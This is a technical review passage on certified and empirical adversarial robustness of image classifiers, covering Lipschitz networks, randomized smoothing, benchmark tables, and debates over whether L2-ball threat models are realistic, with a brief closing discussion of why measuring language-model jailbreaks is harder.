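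The product can also overestimate the true constant. Suppose one layer doubles the first entry of a vector and halves the second, and the next layer does the reverse. Each has a constant of 2, so the product is 4. Together they leave every vector unchanged, so the true constant is 1, and the certified radius is a quarter of what the true constant would give.

A network can still have small margins when every layer's constant is capped at 1. If each of 20 layers shrinks most vectors by a tenth, only 12% of their length is left at the end, so the logits barely respond to the image. Orthogonal matrices preserve the length of every vector, as rotations and reflections do, so any number of them in a row has a constant of exactly 1 and shrinks no direction. A ReLU also has a constant of 1 but sets negative values to zero, so many Lipschitz networks instead use MaxMin, which takes entries in pairs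 and outputs the larger and then the smaller.

Even with orthogonal layers, the certified radius is usually smaller than the distance to the nearest error. The two are equal only if the margin falls at the fastest permitted rate all the way to the decision boundary. If it falls at half that rate, the true distance is twice the certified radius.

Vision transformers, which do well under attack, can't use this method directly. Their attention layers multiply functions of the input by one another, so no finite constant bounds how much the layers' output can change relative to a change in the input. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer with certified radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

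An overestimated constant only makes the certificate too small. Luo and colleagues show, for example, that the softmax has a constant of 1/2, although earlier work gave it as 1. An underestimated constant makes the certificate false. Lai, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss*, warn that two earlier kinds of orthogonal layer rely on iterative approximations that can push the constant above 1. Their own network, BRONet, uses

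$$W = I - 2V(V^\top V)^{-1}V^\top,$$

which is orthogonal for any matrix $V$ with independent columns. If $V$ has a single column, $W$ is a mirror reflection. It reverses the part of a vector that lies along that column and leaves the rest alone.

### BRONet and LipNeXt

A network with a small Lipschitz constant can't give every image a large margin. Lai and colleagues therefore train BRONet with a loss whose gradient shrinks once an image has a large enough margin, leaving more of the network's capacity for images with smaller margins. On CIFAR-100, this loss gave a median certified radius of 0.284, compared with 0.258 for cross-entropy.

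*LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, January 2026) introduced a network with no convolutions. The paper proves that a convolution on a single channel, with the image wrapped around at its edges, preserves length only if its filter has exactly one non-zero entry, equal to 1 or −1. Such a filter only shifts the image and, if the entry is −1, flips its sign. The network therefore shifts a quarter of its channels by one pixel, a sixteenth in each of the four directions, and mixes the channels with orthogonal matrices. Without the shifts, accuracy on unattacked CIFAR-10 images fell from 85.0% to 62.2%.

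Training keeps these matrices orthogonal by multiplying them by small rotations instead of adding a gradient step. The rotations are slightly inexact, so once per epoch the training code replaces each matrix with the nearest orthogonal one. The method requires little enough computation that Hu and colleagues trained networks with up to two billion parameters.

These are the CIFAR-10 results with generated training images:

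| Network | Parameters | Accuracy without attack | Certified at 36/255 | Certified at 72/255 | Certified at 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BRONet | 68 million | 87.2% | 78.3% | 67.4% | 54.5% |
| LipNeXt | 256 million | 88.2% | 79.2% | 68.0% | 54.9% |
| LipNeXt | 512 million | 92.7% | 81.7% | 68.6% | 55.8% |

Doubling LipNeXt's size added 4.5 points of ordinary accuracy but only 0.9 points of certified accuracy at the largest radius. When the models were trained without generated images, certified accuracy at that radius fell from 45.9% with 64 million parameters to 43.3% with 256 million, which Hu and colleagues attribute to overfitting.

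On ImageNet, the largest LipNeXt has 22.4% certified accuracy at a radius of 1, about eight points more than the earlier Lipschitz network in the comparison, and 41.0% accuracy on unattacked images. The same architecture trained for a radius of 36/255 has 41.2% certified accuracy and 57.0% accuracy on unattacked images, so training for the larger radius lowered accuracy on unattacked images by 16 points.

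### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing can certify any classifier $f$, at least in principle, by building a new classifier $g$ around it. To label an image, $g$ adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to many copies, runs $f$ on each, and returns the most common label. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved in 2019 that if the winning label has probability $p > 1/2$ under the noise, then $g$ keeps that label for every change shorter than

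$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution.

The proof bounds how far the probability of the winning label can fall when an attacker moves the centre of the noise by $\delta$. Let $A$ be the set of points to which $f$ gives that label. Before the move, the noise lands in $A$ with probability $p$. The shape of $A$ is unknown, so the bound uses the worst case, which is the shape whose probability falls most after the move. For Gaussian noise, the ratio of the new density to the old one depends only on the position along $\delta$ and rises in that direction. The worst $A$ is therefore the set of points behind a flat boundary perpendicular to $\delta$.

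For the noise to land behind this boundary with probability $p$, the boundary must lie at a distance of $\sigma\Phi^{-1}(p)$ from the image. Moving the centre by $\|\delta\|_2$ towards it reduces the probability to

$$\Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \frac{\|\delta\|_2}{\sigma}\right),$$

which stays above one half as long as $\|\delta\|_2 < \sigma\Phi^{-1}(p)$. With more than half the vote, the label can't lose.

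For $\sigma = 0.5$ and $p = 0.9$, $\Phi^{-1}(0.9) \approx 1.28$, so the certified radius is 0.64. The noise added to a CIFAR-10 image has a typical length of $0.5 \times \sqrt{3072} \approx 28$, more than 40 times that radius.

The same calculation shows that $\sigma\Phi^{-1}(p)$ can't fall by more than the length of the change. Smoothing therefore gives any network a score with a Lipschitz constant of 1, while LipNeXt needs specially designed layers to achieve this.

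The formula assumes that every vote against the winner goes to a single rival. A version described by Lin, Mazumder and colleagues (2026), in *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness*, uses the runner-up's probability $p_B$ as well:

$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right).$$

With $\sigma = 0.5$, $p = 0.6$ and $p_B = 0.1$, this formula gives a radius of 0.38, while the simpler formula gives 0.13. Most implementations use the simpler one because it requires estimating only one probability.

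### Counting the votes

Nobody can compute $p$ exactly for a neural network, so the evaluator estimates it by sampling. The evaluator first classifies a small batch of noisy copies to find the most common label, then classifies a larger second batch of $n$ copies and counts the $k$ that receive that label. The Clopper–Pearson method turns this count into a lower bound on $p$. At confidence level $1-\alpha$, the bound is the $\alpha$-quantile of a beta distribution with parameters $k$ and $n-k+1$.

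If all $n$ votes agree, the bound is $\alpha^{1/n}$, which is still below 1. The sample size therefore puts a ceiling on the radius, however stable the classifier is. For $\sigma = 0.5$ and 99.9% confidence:

| Noisy copies | Lower bound on $p$ if all agree | Largest possible radius |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.933 | 0.75 |
| 1,000 | 0.9931 | 1.23 |
| 10,000 | 0.99931 | 1.60 |
| 100,000 | 0.999931 | 1.91 |
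| 1,000,000 | 0.9999931 | 2.17 |

Each tenfold increase in the number of copies adds less to the maximum radius that can be certified. Well below that maximum, estimating the probability from samples reduces the certified radius only slightly. If 90% of the votes agree, the certified radius is about 0.56 with 1,000 copies and 0.63 with 100,000, close to the 0.64 for a known probability of 0.9.

At 99.9% confidence, each certificate has up to a one in a thousand chance of being wrong. Hu and colleagues consider that risk unacceptable for security-critical uses. It matters much less for measuring robustness, because sampling error in the test set is usually larger. Hu and colleagues also note that most evaluations of smoothing use at most 1,000 images because the method takes so much computation.

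According to *RRISE* (Park, Joe-Wong and colleagues, 2026), certifying the 50,000 ImageNet validation images with 100,000 copies per image would take more than 1,500 hours on the graphics processor that Cohen and colleagues used. A Lipschitz network needs only one pass to certify each image.

### The smoothed classifier is not the base network

A smoothing certificate applies to $g$, not to the single-pass predictions of $f$. An adversarial example for $f$ may lie in a small region that $f$ mislabels. Most noisy copies of that image fall outside the region, so $g$ can still label it correctly. Anyone who wants the guarantee has to deploy $g$, run the extra passes its vote requires, and accept any accuracy lost to the noise.

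Attacks have to target $g$ as well, because accuracy under an attack on $f$ isn't an upper bound on the robust accuracy of $g$. It therefore can't be combined with the certificate's lower bound to give a range for the robust accuracy of $g$.

$f$ must classify noisy images accurately, or $p$ will be low and the certified radius small. Developers can train $f$ on noisy images or put a denoiser in front of an existing classifier. The denoiser is now often a diffusion model that removes all the noise in one step. This method comes with a proof, unlike DiffPure, which uses similar parts, because the certified classifier takes a vote over many noise samples. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues used the denoising method in 2022 to certify 71% accuracy on ImageNet at a radius of 0.5. That is higher than LipNeXt's 41.2% at the smaller radius of 0.14, though some of the difference may come from the pretrained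 classifier.

Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, report the best certified L2 accuracy up to that point on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. The one-step denoiser used in diffusion-denoised smoothing leaves an error in the image equal to $\sigma$ times the difference between the true and the estimated noise. They search for noise that makes this error most likely to cause a misclassification, and train the classifier on the resulting images.

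With 100,000 copies, $\sigma = 0.25$ can't certify any radius above 0.95. Increasing $\sigma$ to 1 raises this limit to 3.8, but the noise then hides so much of the image that accuracy at small radii falls. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) chooses $\sigma$ separately for each image. An attacker might then alter the image to change $\sigma$, so the method also smooths the model that chooses $\sigma$. If the choice of $\sigma$ is certified within $R_\sigma$ and the label within $R_c$, the final radius is the smaller of the two.

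This increased computation at inference by about 60%. On CIFAR-10, certified accuracy at radii of 0.5, 0.75 and 1.0 was 15.6%, 20.0% and 15.7% higher than with earlier methods that adapt the noise to the image. These gains are relative, so a 15.6% gain on a base of 50% would be about eight percentage points.

*Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity* (2026) reports certified accuracy at a radius of 2.0 of 12.5% on CIFAR-10 and 24.8% on ImageNet with $\sigma = 0.5$, and 8.5% on CIFAR-10 with $\sigma = 0.25$. Under the standard formula for input noise, certifying that radius with $\sigma = 0.25$ would take about $10^{16}$ unanimous votes per image. The certificate must therefore rest on some other argument, and the figures aren't directly comparable with those of standard smoothing.

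### Cheaper certificates in 2026

RRISE trains a second network, the surrogate, to predict the winning class's share of the votes from the clean image. Park and colleagues then use a separate set of images to find an offset that covers the surrogate's overestimates, and subtract it from every prediction. If the surrogate predicts 0.95, the offset is 0.03 and $\sigma = 0.5$, the radius is $0.5 \times \Phi^{-1}(0.92) \approx 0.70$. One pass through the surrogate replaces up to 10,000 passes through the classifier, and certified accuracy stayed within 0.84 points of the sampled result. It takes about 100,000 images for the computation saved to match the computation spent preparing the surrogate.

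The guarantee holds with high probability over images drawn from the same distribution as the calibration images, but an attacked image doesn't come from that distribution. The proof also applies only to the smoothed classifier, while the deployed system returns the surrogate's label. When the certified radius is positive, the two very probably agree on the original image, but they aren't guaranteed to agree on an altered one. RRISE is therefore better suited to estimating certified accuracy on a clean test set than to defending a system.

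Lin and colleagues avoid most of the noisy passes by treating the network's features as a linear function near the image. They compute an approximate distribution for the noisy logits and draw the votes from it. Certification took almost ten times less computation than ordinary smoothing, and up to 494 times less time on small devices, without any training on noisy images. They offer a theoretical justification for the certificates, but a confidence bound on simulated votes doesn't cover the error of the linear approximation, which is most accurate for small noise. It covers only the sampling error.

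### Attack and proof on the same network

Lai and colleagues ran AutoAttack on a version of BRONet with 37 million parameters, at the same L2 radii as its certificates. Without an attack, accuracy was 81.1% on CIFAR-10, 54.3% on CIFAR-100 and 41.0% on Tiny-ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet. The last column gives the share of images that neither the attack nor the proof settled:

| Dataset | Radius | Certified accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Undecided |
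|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 36/255 | 69.9% | 76.1% | 6.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 72/255 | 55.3% | 69.7% | 14.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 108/255 | 40.4% | 62.6% | 22.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | 36/255 | 40.0% | 47.3% | 7.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | 72/255 | 28.7% | 41.0% | 12.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | 108/255 | 19.4% | 35.5% | 16.1% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 36/255 | 29.2% | 36.3% | 7.1% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 72/255 | 19.7% | 31.7% | 12.0% |
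| Tiny-ImageNet | 108/255 | 12.3% | 27.5% | 15.2% |

At 108/255, more than a fifth of the CIFAR-10 test images are neither certified nor misclassified under attack. The true robust accuracy is near the certified accuracy if the attack is weak, or near the accuracy under attack if the proof is loose. A loose proof seems more likely, because the proof assumes that the margin falls at the fastest possible rate, and because stronger attacks have hardly improved on AutoAttack for networks trained for L2 robustness, although those tests didn't include BRONet. On CIFAR-10, accuracy under attack at 72/255 (69.7%) almost equals certified accuracy at 36/255 (69.9%), so the certified radii are roughly half the distances at which AutoAttack finds errors.

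Accuracy under attack is always higher than certified accuracy, and Lai and colleagues take this as a sign that the certificates are correct. But the gaps are so wide that the certificates could be somewhat too large and still pass this test.

A tighter proof wouldn't recover the accuracy lost by constraining the network to make a proof possible. Even if every undecided image were robust, this BRONet's robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 would be 62.6% at a radius of 0.42. An adversarially trained WideResNet-70-16, also trained without additional images, had 74.5% robust accuracy under AutoAttack at the larger radius of 0.5. The WideResNet is about seven times as large, so the Lipschitz constraint may not account for the whole difference. Networks without certificates also lose accuracy. *VanillaBench* found that robust models on average label fewer unattacked images correctly than ordinary ones,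 though the loss was smallest for L2.

Some published comparisons of certified accuracy with accuracy under attack don't give lower and upper bounds on the same quantity. *Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity*, for example, plots certified L2 accuracy beside accuracy under L∞ attacks. An L2 certificate can be converted to an L∞ one, but the resulting bound is loose. On CIFAR-10, an L2 certificate of 108/255 covers every L∞ change of up to $108/(255\sqrt{3072})$, or about 1.95/255. For a larger BRONet, this guarantees 42.5% robust accuracy at that L∞ radius, while accuracy under AutoAttack is 68.8% at 2/255.

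For smoothed classifiers, a wide gap between certified accuracy and accuracy under attack may be due in large part to the attack. *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) reports that accuracy under transfer attacks was 16 to 32 points higher than certified accuracy, and attributes this to the conservative Clopper–Pearson bound. With many noisy copies, that bound shortens a typical radius by only a few per cent. The proof's worst-case assumption about the base classifier and the choice of attack probably both matter more. Examples made on another model may miss many errors that a white-box attack on the smoothed classifier's vote would find.

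## What an L2 ball does and does not stand for

Robust accuracy counts every change in the predicted label inside the ball as an error, which is justified only if the true label stays the same throughout the ball. The radii that Croce and colleagues adopted from earlier papers are meant to meet this condition, though Scionis and colleagues call the use of a single radius arbitrary.

If the radius is too large, the test penalises a classifier for changing its label when what the picture shows has changed, and if it is too small, the test leaves out changes that no person would care about. An L2 ball can have both faults for the same image, because some changes with a small L2 norm alter what the picture shows and some with a large norm don't.

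### Comparing 0.5 in L2 with 8/255 in L∞

The standard CIFAR-10 radii are 0.5 in L2 and 8/255, or about 0.031, in L∞. The L2 figure looks 16 times larger, but the L∞ limit applies to each of the 3,072 entries separately. A change that uses the full allowance everywhere has an L2 length of

$$\frac{8}{255}\sqrt{3072} \approx 1.74,$$

which is more than three times the standard L2 radius. Even a random change within the L∞ limit has a length of about 1.0.

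Neither ball contains the other, since an L2 attacker can spend the whole length on one entry:

| Ball | Largest change to one entry, in grey levels | Greatest L2 length |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L2 radius 0.5 | 127.5 | 0.5 |
| CIFAR-10, L∞ radius 8/255 | 8 | 1.74 |
| ImageNet, L2 radius 3 | 255 | 3 |
| ImageNet, L∞ radius 4/255 | 4 | 6.09 |

A network with 85% robust accuracy in L2 is not necessarily more robust than one with 74% in L∞, because the two scores come from different sets of images. Converting between the two norms also matters for judging whether an L2 radius of 0.5 is safe, because most experiments with human labellers used L∞.

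### When the right answer changes and the classifier's doesn't

An invariance-based adversarial example is an image changed so that people would label it differently but the classifier does not. Unlike an ordinary adversarial example, which exploits a classifier that is too sensitive, it exploits one that isn't sensitive enough.

Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2019), in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, construct an L2 case with two classes of points on concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, one of radius 1 and the other of radius 1.3. The classifier computes a point's distance from the centre but ignores ten of the 500 coordinates. It is right on nearly all random points because those ten account for only about 2% of the squared distance.

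An attacker can take a point on the inner sphere and stretch only the ten coordinates the classifier ignores until the point reaches the outer sphere. For a typical point, this takes a change of length 0.70. The true class is then different, but the classifier's output does not change. An ordinary attack that keeps the point on the inner sphere can't succeed there, so it would miss this flaw.

The same paper describes an MNIST classifier that turns every pixel fully black or white before labelling the digit. This makes the classifier very robust in L∞, because small changes rarely push a pixel past the threshold. But a faint stroke just below the threshold disappears, so two images that a person reads as different digits can become identical.

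### What people saw on MNIST

Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, tested whether such changes fit inside the balls within which MNIST defences were meant to be robust. For each test digit, their algorithm found the closest training digit of another class, allowing small rotations and shifts, and then altered the test digit to resemble it. One author also edited 50 digits by hand.

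Forty people each labelled 100 digits, half of them unmodified. A change counted as successful if at least 70% of labellers agreed on a new label. On the unmodified digits, all labellers agreed for 98 out of 100. The attacks used L0 and L∞:

| Change | Labelled differently by people |
|---|---|
| L0, about 26 pixels | 55% |
| L∞, 0.3, automatic | 21% |
| L∞, 0.3, by hand | 26% |
| L∞, 0.4, automatic | 37% |
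| L∞, 0.4, by hand | 88% |

Tramèr and colleagues then checked how often several networks agreed with the new human labels on the successful examples:

| Change | No defence | Trained for L∞, radius 0.3 | Trained for L2, radius 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | 80% | 56% | 27% |
| L∞, 0.3 | 33% | 0% | 5% |
| L∞, 0.4 | 51% | 16% | 19% |

The networks trained for robustness did worse in every row. The L2 training did not cover changes this large, since an L∞ change of 0.3 on MNIST can have an L2 length of 8.4. Still, training the network to ignore small changes seems to have made it ignore some large, meaningful ones too. The undefended network also got most of the 0.3 examples wrong, so robustness training doesn't explain all the errors.

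One network had a certified accuracy of 87% at an L∞ radius of 0.4. On the 100 automatically generated examples at that radius, its output matched the original label 96% of the time but the human label only 63% of the time. On the 50 handmade examples, it matched the human label 12% of the time. The proof that the network's label stays constant within the radius is correct, but for many of these images the label should have changed.

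Tramèr and colleagues argue that a network can be this stable and still score well on the test set because clean datasets contain shortcuts that are more robust than the real task. In MNIST, for example, the number of bright pixels is a fairly good clue that a digit is an 8, and small changes to the image hardly affect it, but a person wouldn't use it. High robust accuracy on a test set therefore can't show that the radius was sensible.

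Adding rotations and shifts to the training images made networks agree with people more often, but networks trained for large L∞ radii still agreed with people less often than an undefended one. *On the Effect of Adversarial Training Against Invariance-based Adversarial Examples* (2023) reported that no method yet improved robustness to invariance-based examples while keeping robustness to ordinary adversarial examples.

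### Is 0.5 small enough?

The MNIST results don't carry over directly to CIFAR-10 at an L2 radius of 0.5, where the allowed change is far smaller. Tramèr and colleagues cite two studies that used CIFAR-10 images. In one, L∞ changes of 25/255 reliably fooled people labelling the images. In the other, L∞ changes of 32/255 could gradually turn one class into another. Those limits allow L2 lengths of up to 5.4 and 7.0, more than ten times the standard radius.

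So a radius of 0.5 is probably safe for most CIFAR-10 images. But neither study tested people on perturbations of that length, and an image that already divides human labellers might need very little change to alter the majority label. Tramèr and colleagues also found the problem at small radii. MNIST networks trained to be robust at L∞ radii below 0.1 were more vulnerable to invariance-based examples than an undefended network.

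On ImageNet, large changes of the same L2 length can differ in whether they alter what a picture shows. Tramèr and colleagues pasted a pineapple over a goldfinch with a change of L2 length 19, and a strawberry over a hermit crab with one of length 22. Random noise of the same length left each picture looking the same to a person. A classifier that ignores every change of length 19 would miss the pineapple. These lengths are more than six times the usual ImageNet radius of 3, but hiding a smaller object takes a shorter change. Changing each colour channel by 0.1 over a patch of 17 by 17 pixels gives a length of about 2.9, which might be enough to blend a small, faint object into its background.

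The opposite mismatch appears at much shorter distances. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) point out in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* that shifting an image sideways by one pixel is barely noticeable but usually counts as a large change in any of these norms. In a 32 by 32 image with a single vertical edge between black and white, the shift changes 96 entries by 1, which gives an L2 distance of 9.8, almost 20 times the CIFAR-10 radius.

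An ideal distance would fix both problems by placing every image with the same true label as the original closer to it than any image with a different label. Tramèr and colleagues prove that finding such a distance is as hard as solving the classification task, because anyone who had it could label a new image by its nearest labelled neighbour. Researchers can still look for imperfect distances that match human vision better than L2 does.

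### Changes outside the ball

Rotations and patches mostly fall outside the standard L2 balls. Rotating a CIFAR-10 image by three degrees moves points near its border by almost a pixel, so the L2 length of the change can be several times the radius. A 50×50-pixel patch covers 5% of a 224×224 ImageNet image, and if it changes every channel value it covers by half the range, the change has an L2 length of about 43. Robust accuracy at a radius of 3 therefore gives no guarantee against rotations or patches.

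Training for L2 robustness may still help with other changes. Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, trained networks on 100 ImageNet classes and ran six attacks that the networks had not met in training:

- An L1 attack.
- An elastic attack that warps the image smoothly.
- A JPEG attack that changes the coefficients of the compressed image.
- Attacks that add fog, snow or a striped texture called Gabor noise, and adjust it to cause errors.

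The score for each attack adds up the network's accuracy at six strengths and divides it by the best total that training against that same attack achieved. A score of 50 therefore means half as many correct labels as a specialised defence, not 50% accuracy. The radii below are converted from what appears to be a scale of 0 to 255:

| Training | Accuracy without attack | Score against L2 | Mean score against the six attacks |
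|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.7% | 17.2 | 14.0 |
| L2, 0.6 | 86.6% | 49.4 | 27.1 |
| L2, 2.4 | 84.7% | 71.6 | 40.0 |
| L2, 9.4 | 76.8% | 88.5 | 50.7 |
| L2, 18.8 | 68.3% | 87.7 | 50.5 |
| L∞, 4/255 | 83.9% | 73.6 | 42.3 |
| L∞, 32/255 | 70.8% | 41.9 | 31.8 |

Except for fog, L2 training helped against every attack, including warping and snow, which look nothing like an L2 perturbation. The gains levelled off at about half of what specialised training achieves, and accuracy on unattacked images fell by ten points. Training against L2 and L∞ together took twice the computation and raised the best mean score only from 50.7 to 50.9.

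The strength of the attack affects the conclusion. One L2-trained network withstood mild elastic warping well but failed against stronger warping. A companion paper, *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types* (Kang, Sun and colleagues, 2019), therefore recommends testing a wide range of perturbation sizes before concluding that robustness to one kind of change carries over to another.

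Methods other than adversarial training can also provide some of this robustness. AugMix, which trains on random mixtures of ordinary image edits, raised the mean score of a standard ResNet-50 from 13.2 to 23.2. That is much less than L2 training achieved, but AugMix also slightly improved the model's accuracy on unattacked images.

The evidence on blur comes from common corruptions, a set of image changes that also includes noise and weather effects. Croce and colleagues found that robust CIFAR-10 networks, particularly those trained for L2, tend to label corrupted images significantly better than ordinary networks. Nobody optimises these corruptions against the classifier, so the result applies to accidental image changes rather than attacks.

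### Do real attackers make small changes?

Gilmer and colleagues question whether the standard game, in which the attacker may make only small changes to a randomly chosen image, is a realistic model of security. They looked for a real system whose attackers would have to make unnoticeable changes, and found no convincing example.

An attacker may have no reason to keep an image within a small L2 distance of an original. Someone illegally streaming a boxing match wants to get past a copyright filter, but the viewers also want the stream to get through and will put up with cropping or a thick border. A spammer can design an image from scratch, so there is no original to stay close to. A vandal who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign can knock the sign over, which takes no knowledge of machine learning and works in any light.

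Gilmer and colleagues also tested Mądry and colleagues' L∞-trained MNIST network with attacks that preserve the digit but don't limit the distance from the original image. Changing only background pixels reduced its accuracy to 0%. Drawing a line across the digit at a random angle also fooled the network, after a median of six tries and without access to its parameters.

The simplest attack is to submit unmodified images until the classifier gets one wrong, and any defence that lowers accuracy on unmodified images makes this easier. The best L2 network of 2019 labelled 90.83% of unmodified CIFAR-10 images correctly, so this attack would need about 11 images on average. It would need about 19 against the undefended network on RobustBench, which labelled 94.78% correctly. This objection has weakened since, because the best L2 network of 2025 reaches 97.00% and would take about 33 images.

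Ian Goodfellow, a co-author, disagreed with part of this argument and put his dissent in the paper. In his view, a standard test set is no closer to real use than a test with an attacker always present, and developers should estimate how often attacks will happen. For those two older networks, the calculation is short. If a share $p$ of inputs come from an attacker who stays within the L2 radius, the robust network gets more labels right when

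$$90.83\,(1-p) + 69.24\,p > 94.78\,(1-p),$$

or when $p$ is above 5.4%. Attackers who can leave the ball would change the sum.

Gilmer and colleagues report that Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy intended small perturbations as a toy problem that would be easy to evaluate, and hoped that solutions would carry over to other problems. Gilmer and colleagues judged that, by 2018, the solutions had not carried over, but later results from Kang and colleagues suggest that L2 training partly did.

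### The case for a minimal test

Carlini and colleagues, again including Goodfellow, accept that the standard game is very limited but defend it because it is precise enough to produce measurable results, and because a model that fails it will almost certainly fail against more realistic attackers. Croce and colleagues call robustness to small perturbations necessary but not sufficient, and warn that a good score doesn't guarantee safety in deployment.

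The argument from necessity is strongest when the attacker controls the pixels. The pirate can add a faint pattern to the video as well as crop it, and so can evade a filter that fails inside the ball. The argument is weaker when the attacker can only put stickers on a road sign, or can't get enough information about the model to find the pattern. It also depends on the radius. If the ball is large enough to include images with a different true label, a good classifier should fail the test, because its prediction should change when the true label does.

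Tramèr and colleagues suggest that pursuing robustness in these norms may be a futile way to achieve general robustness. That seems too strong for L2 at small radii, given the gains on corrupted images and unforeseen attacks. But their results are a good reason not to keep raising the radius as networks improve.

Seven years after Gilmer and colleagues' paper, Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, still described even this toy problem as largely unsolved. They are mainly concerned that researchers have moved on to language models, where it is harder to define success, search for attacks and measure the results. An image attack succeeds if the label is wrong, whereas a jailbreak, a prompt that gets a language model past its safeguards, succeeds if the answer is harmful. Harmfulness has no formal definition, and researchers often leave the decision to another language model, which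 makes mistakes of its own.

Finding adversarial inputs is also harder for language models than for image classifiers. Image attackers can follow a gradient through continuous pixel values, and these automated attacks find worse failures than people do. Text is discrete, and Rando and colleagues report that human experts still outperformed automated attacks on language models. Text also has no obvious equivalent of the L2 ball. A distance limit makes sense for images because replacing a cat with a dog should change the label, whereas a harmful answer is unacceptable whatever the prompt was. Many companies also update their language models without notice, so researchers cannot repeat a test on the same system.

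They discuss the objection that the newer problems are harder because they are the real ones, and that the field was right to drop the toy version. They answer that research on a real vulnerability is worthwhile even if the problem is vague, but that research meant to build understanding should start with problems precise enough to measure, because failure on those would leave little hope for the vaguer ones. "Largely unsolved" fairly describes ImageNet and L∞. It is less accurate for L2-trained CIFAR-10 networks, which now lose about 11 points of accuracy under attack at a radius of 0.5, although that result covers only small images, ten classes and one short distance.

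### The size of the region that a network calls "cat"

A paper from March 2026 offers a geometric explanation for why the problem has lasted. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, study the set of all possible images that a network assigns to a class with more than 90% confidence. To sample it, they start from random noise and follow the gradient until the network is that confident. They then estimate how many dimensions the samples fill, using the participation ratio

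$$\frac{\left(\sum_j \lambda_j\right)^2}{\sum_j \lambda_j^2},$$

where $\lambda_j$ is the variance of the samples along the $j$-th principal direction. If the variances in three directions are 4, 1 and 1, the ratio is 36/18 = 2.

For an undefended CIFAR-10 network, the ratio, a measure of dimension, was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072, compared with about 10 for real photographs of one class. If the region that the network calls "cat" extends in nearly every direction, then any picture of a dog is probably close to it, and a small change can move the picture into that region. Across 18 networks, higher robust accuracy was associated with lower dimension. The most robust networks still had a ratio of about 250, and samples from a few of their lowest-dimensional classes looked like recognisable horses, dogs or deer instead of noise.

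The correlation may be partly built into the method. A noise image needs only a tiny change before an undefended network classifies it confidently, so that network's samples are still almost pure noise, which varies in every direction. A robust network requires a larger change, which leaves less of the noise. The measured dimension would then be partly an effect of low robustness as well as a possible cause. Salvatore and colleagues support the causal claim with a simplified model in which the regions are ellipsoids. Training a network to have low-dimensional regions would test the claim more directly, but none of the 18 networks was trained that way.

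All the robust accuracies in the study are for L∞ at 8/255. The theory uses Euclidean distance, so it should predict the same pattern for L2 robust accuracy, but the experiments don't test this.
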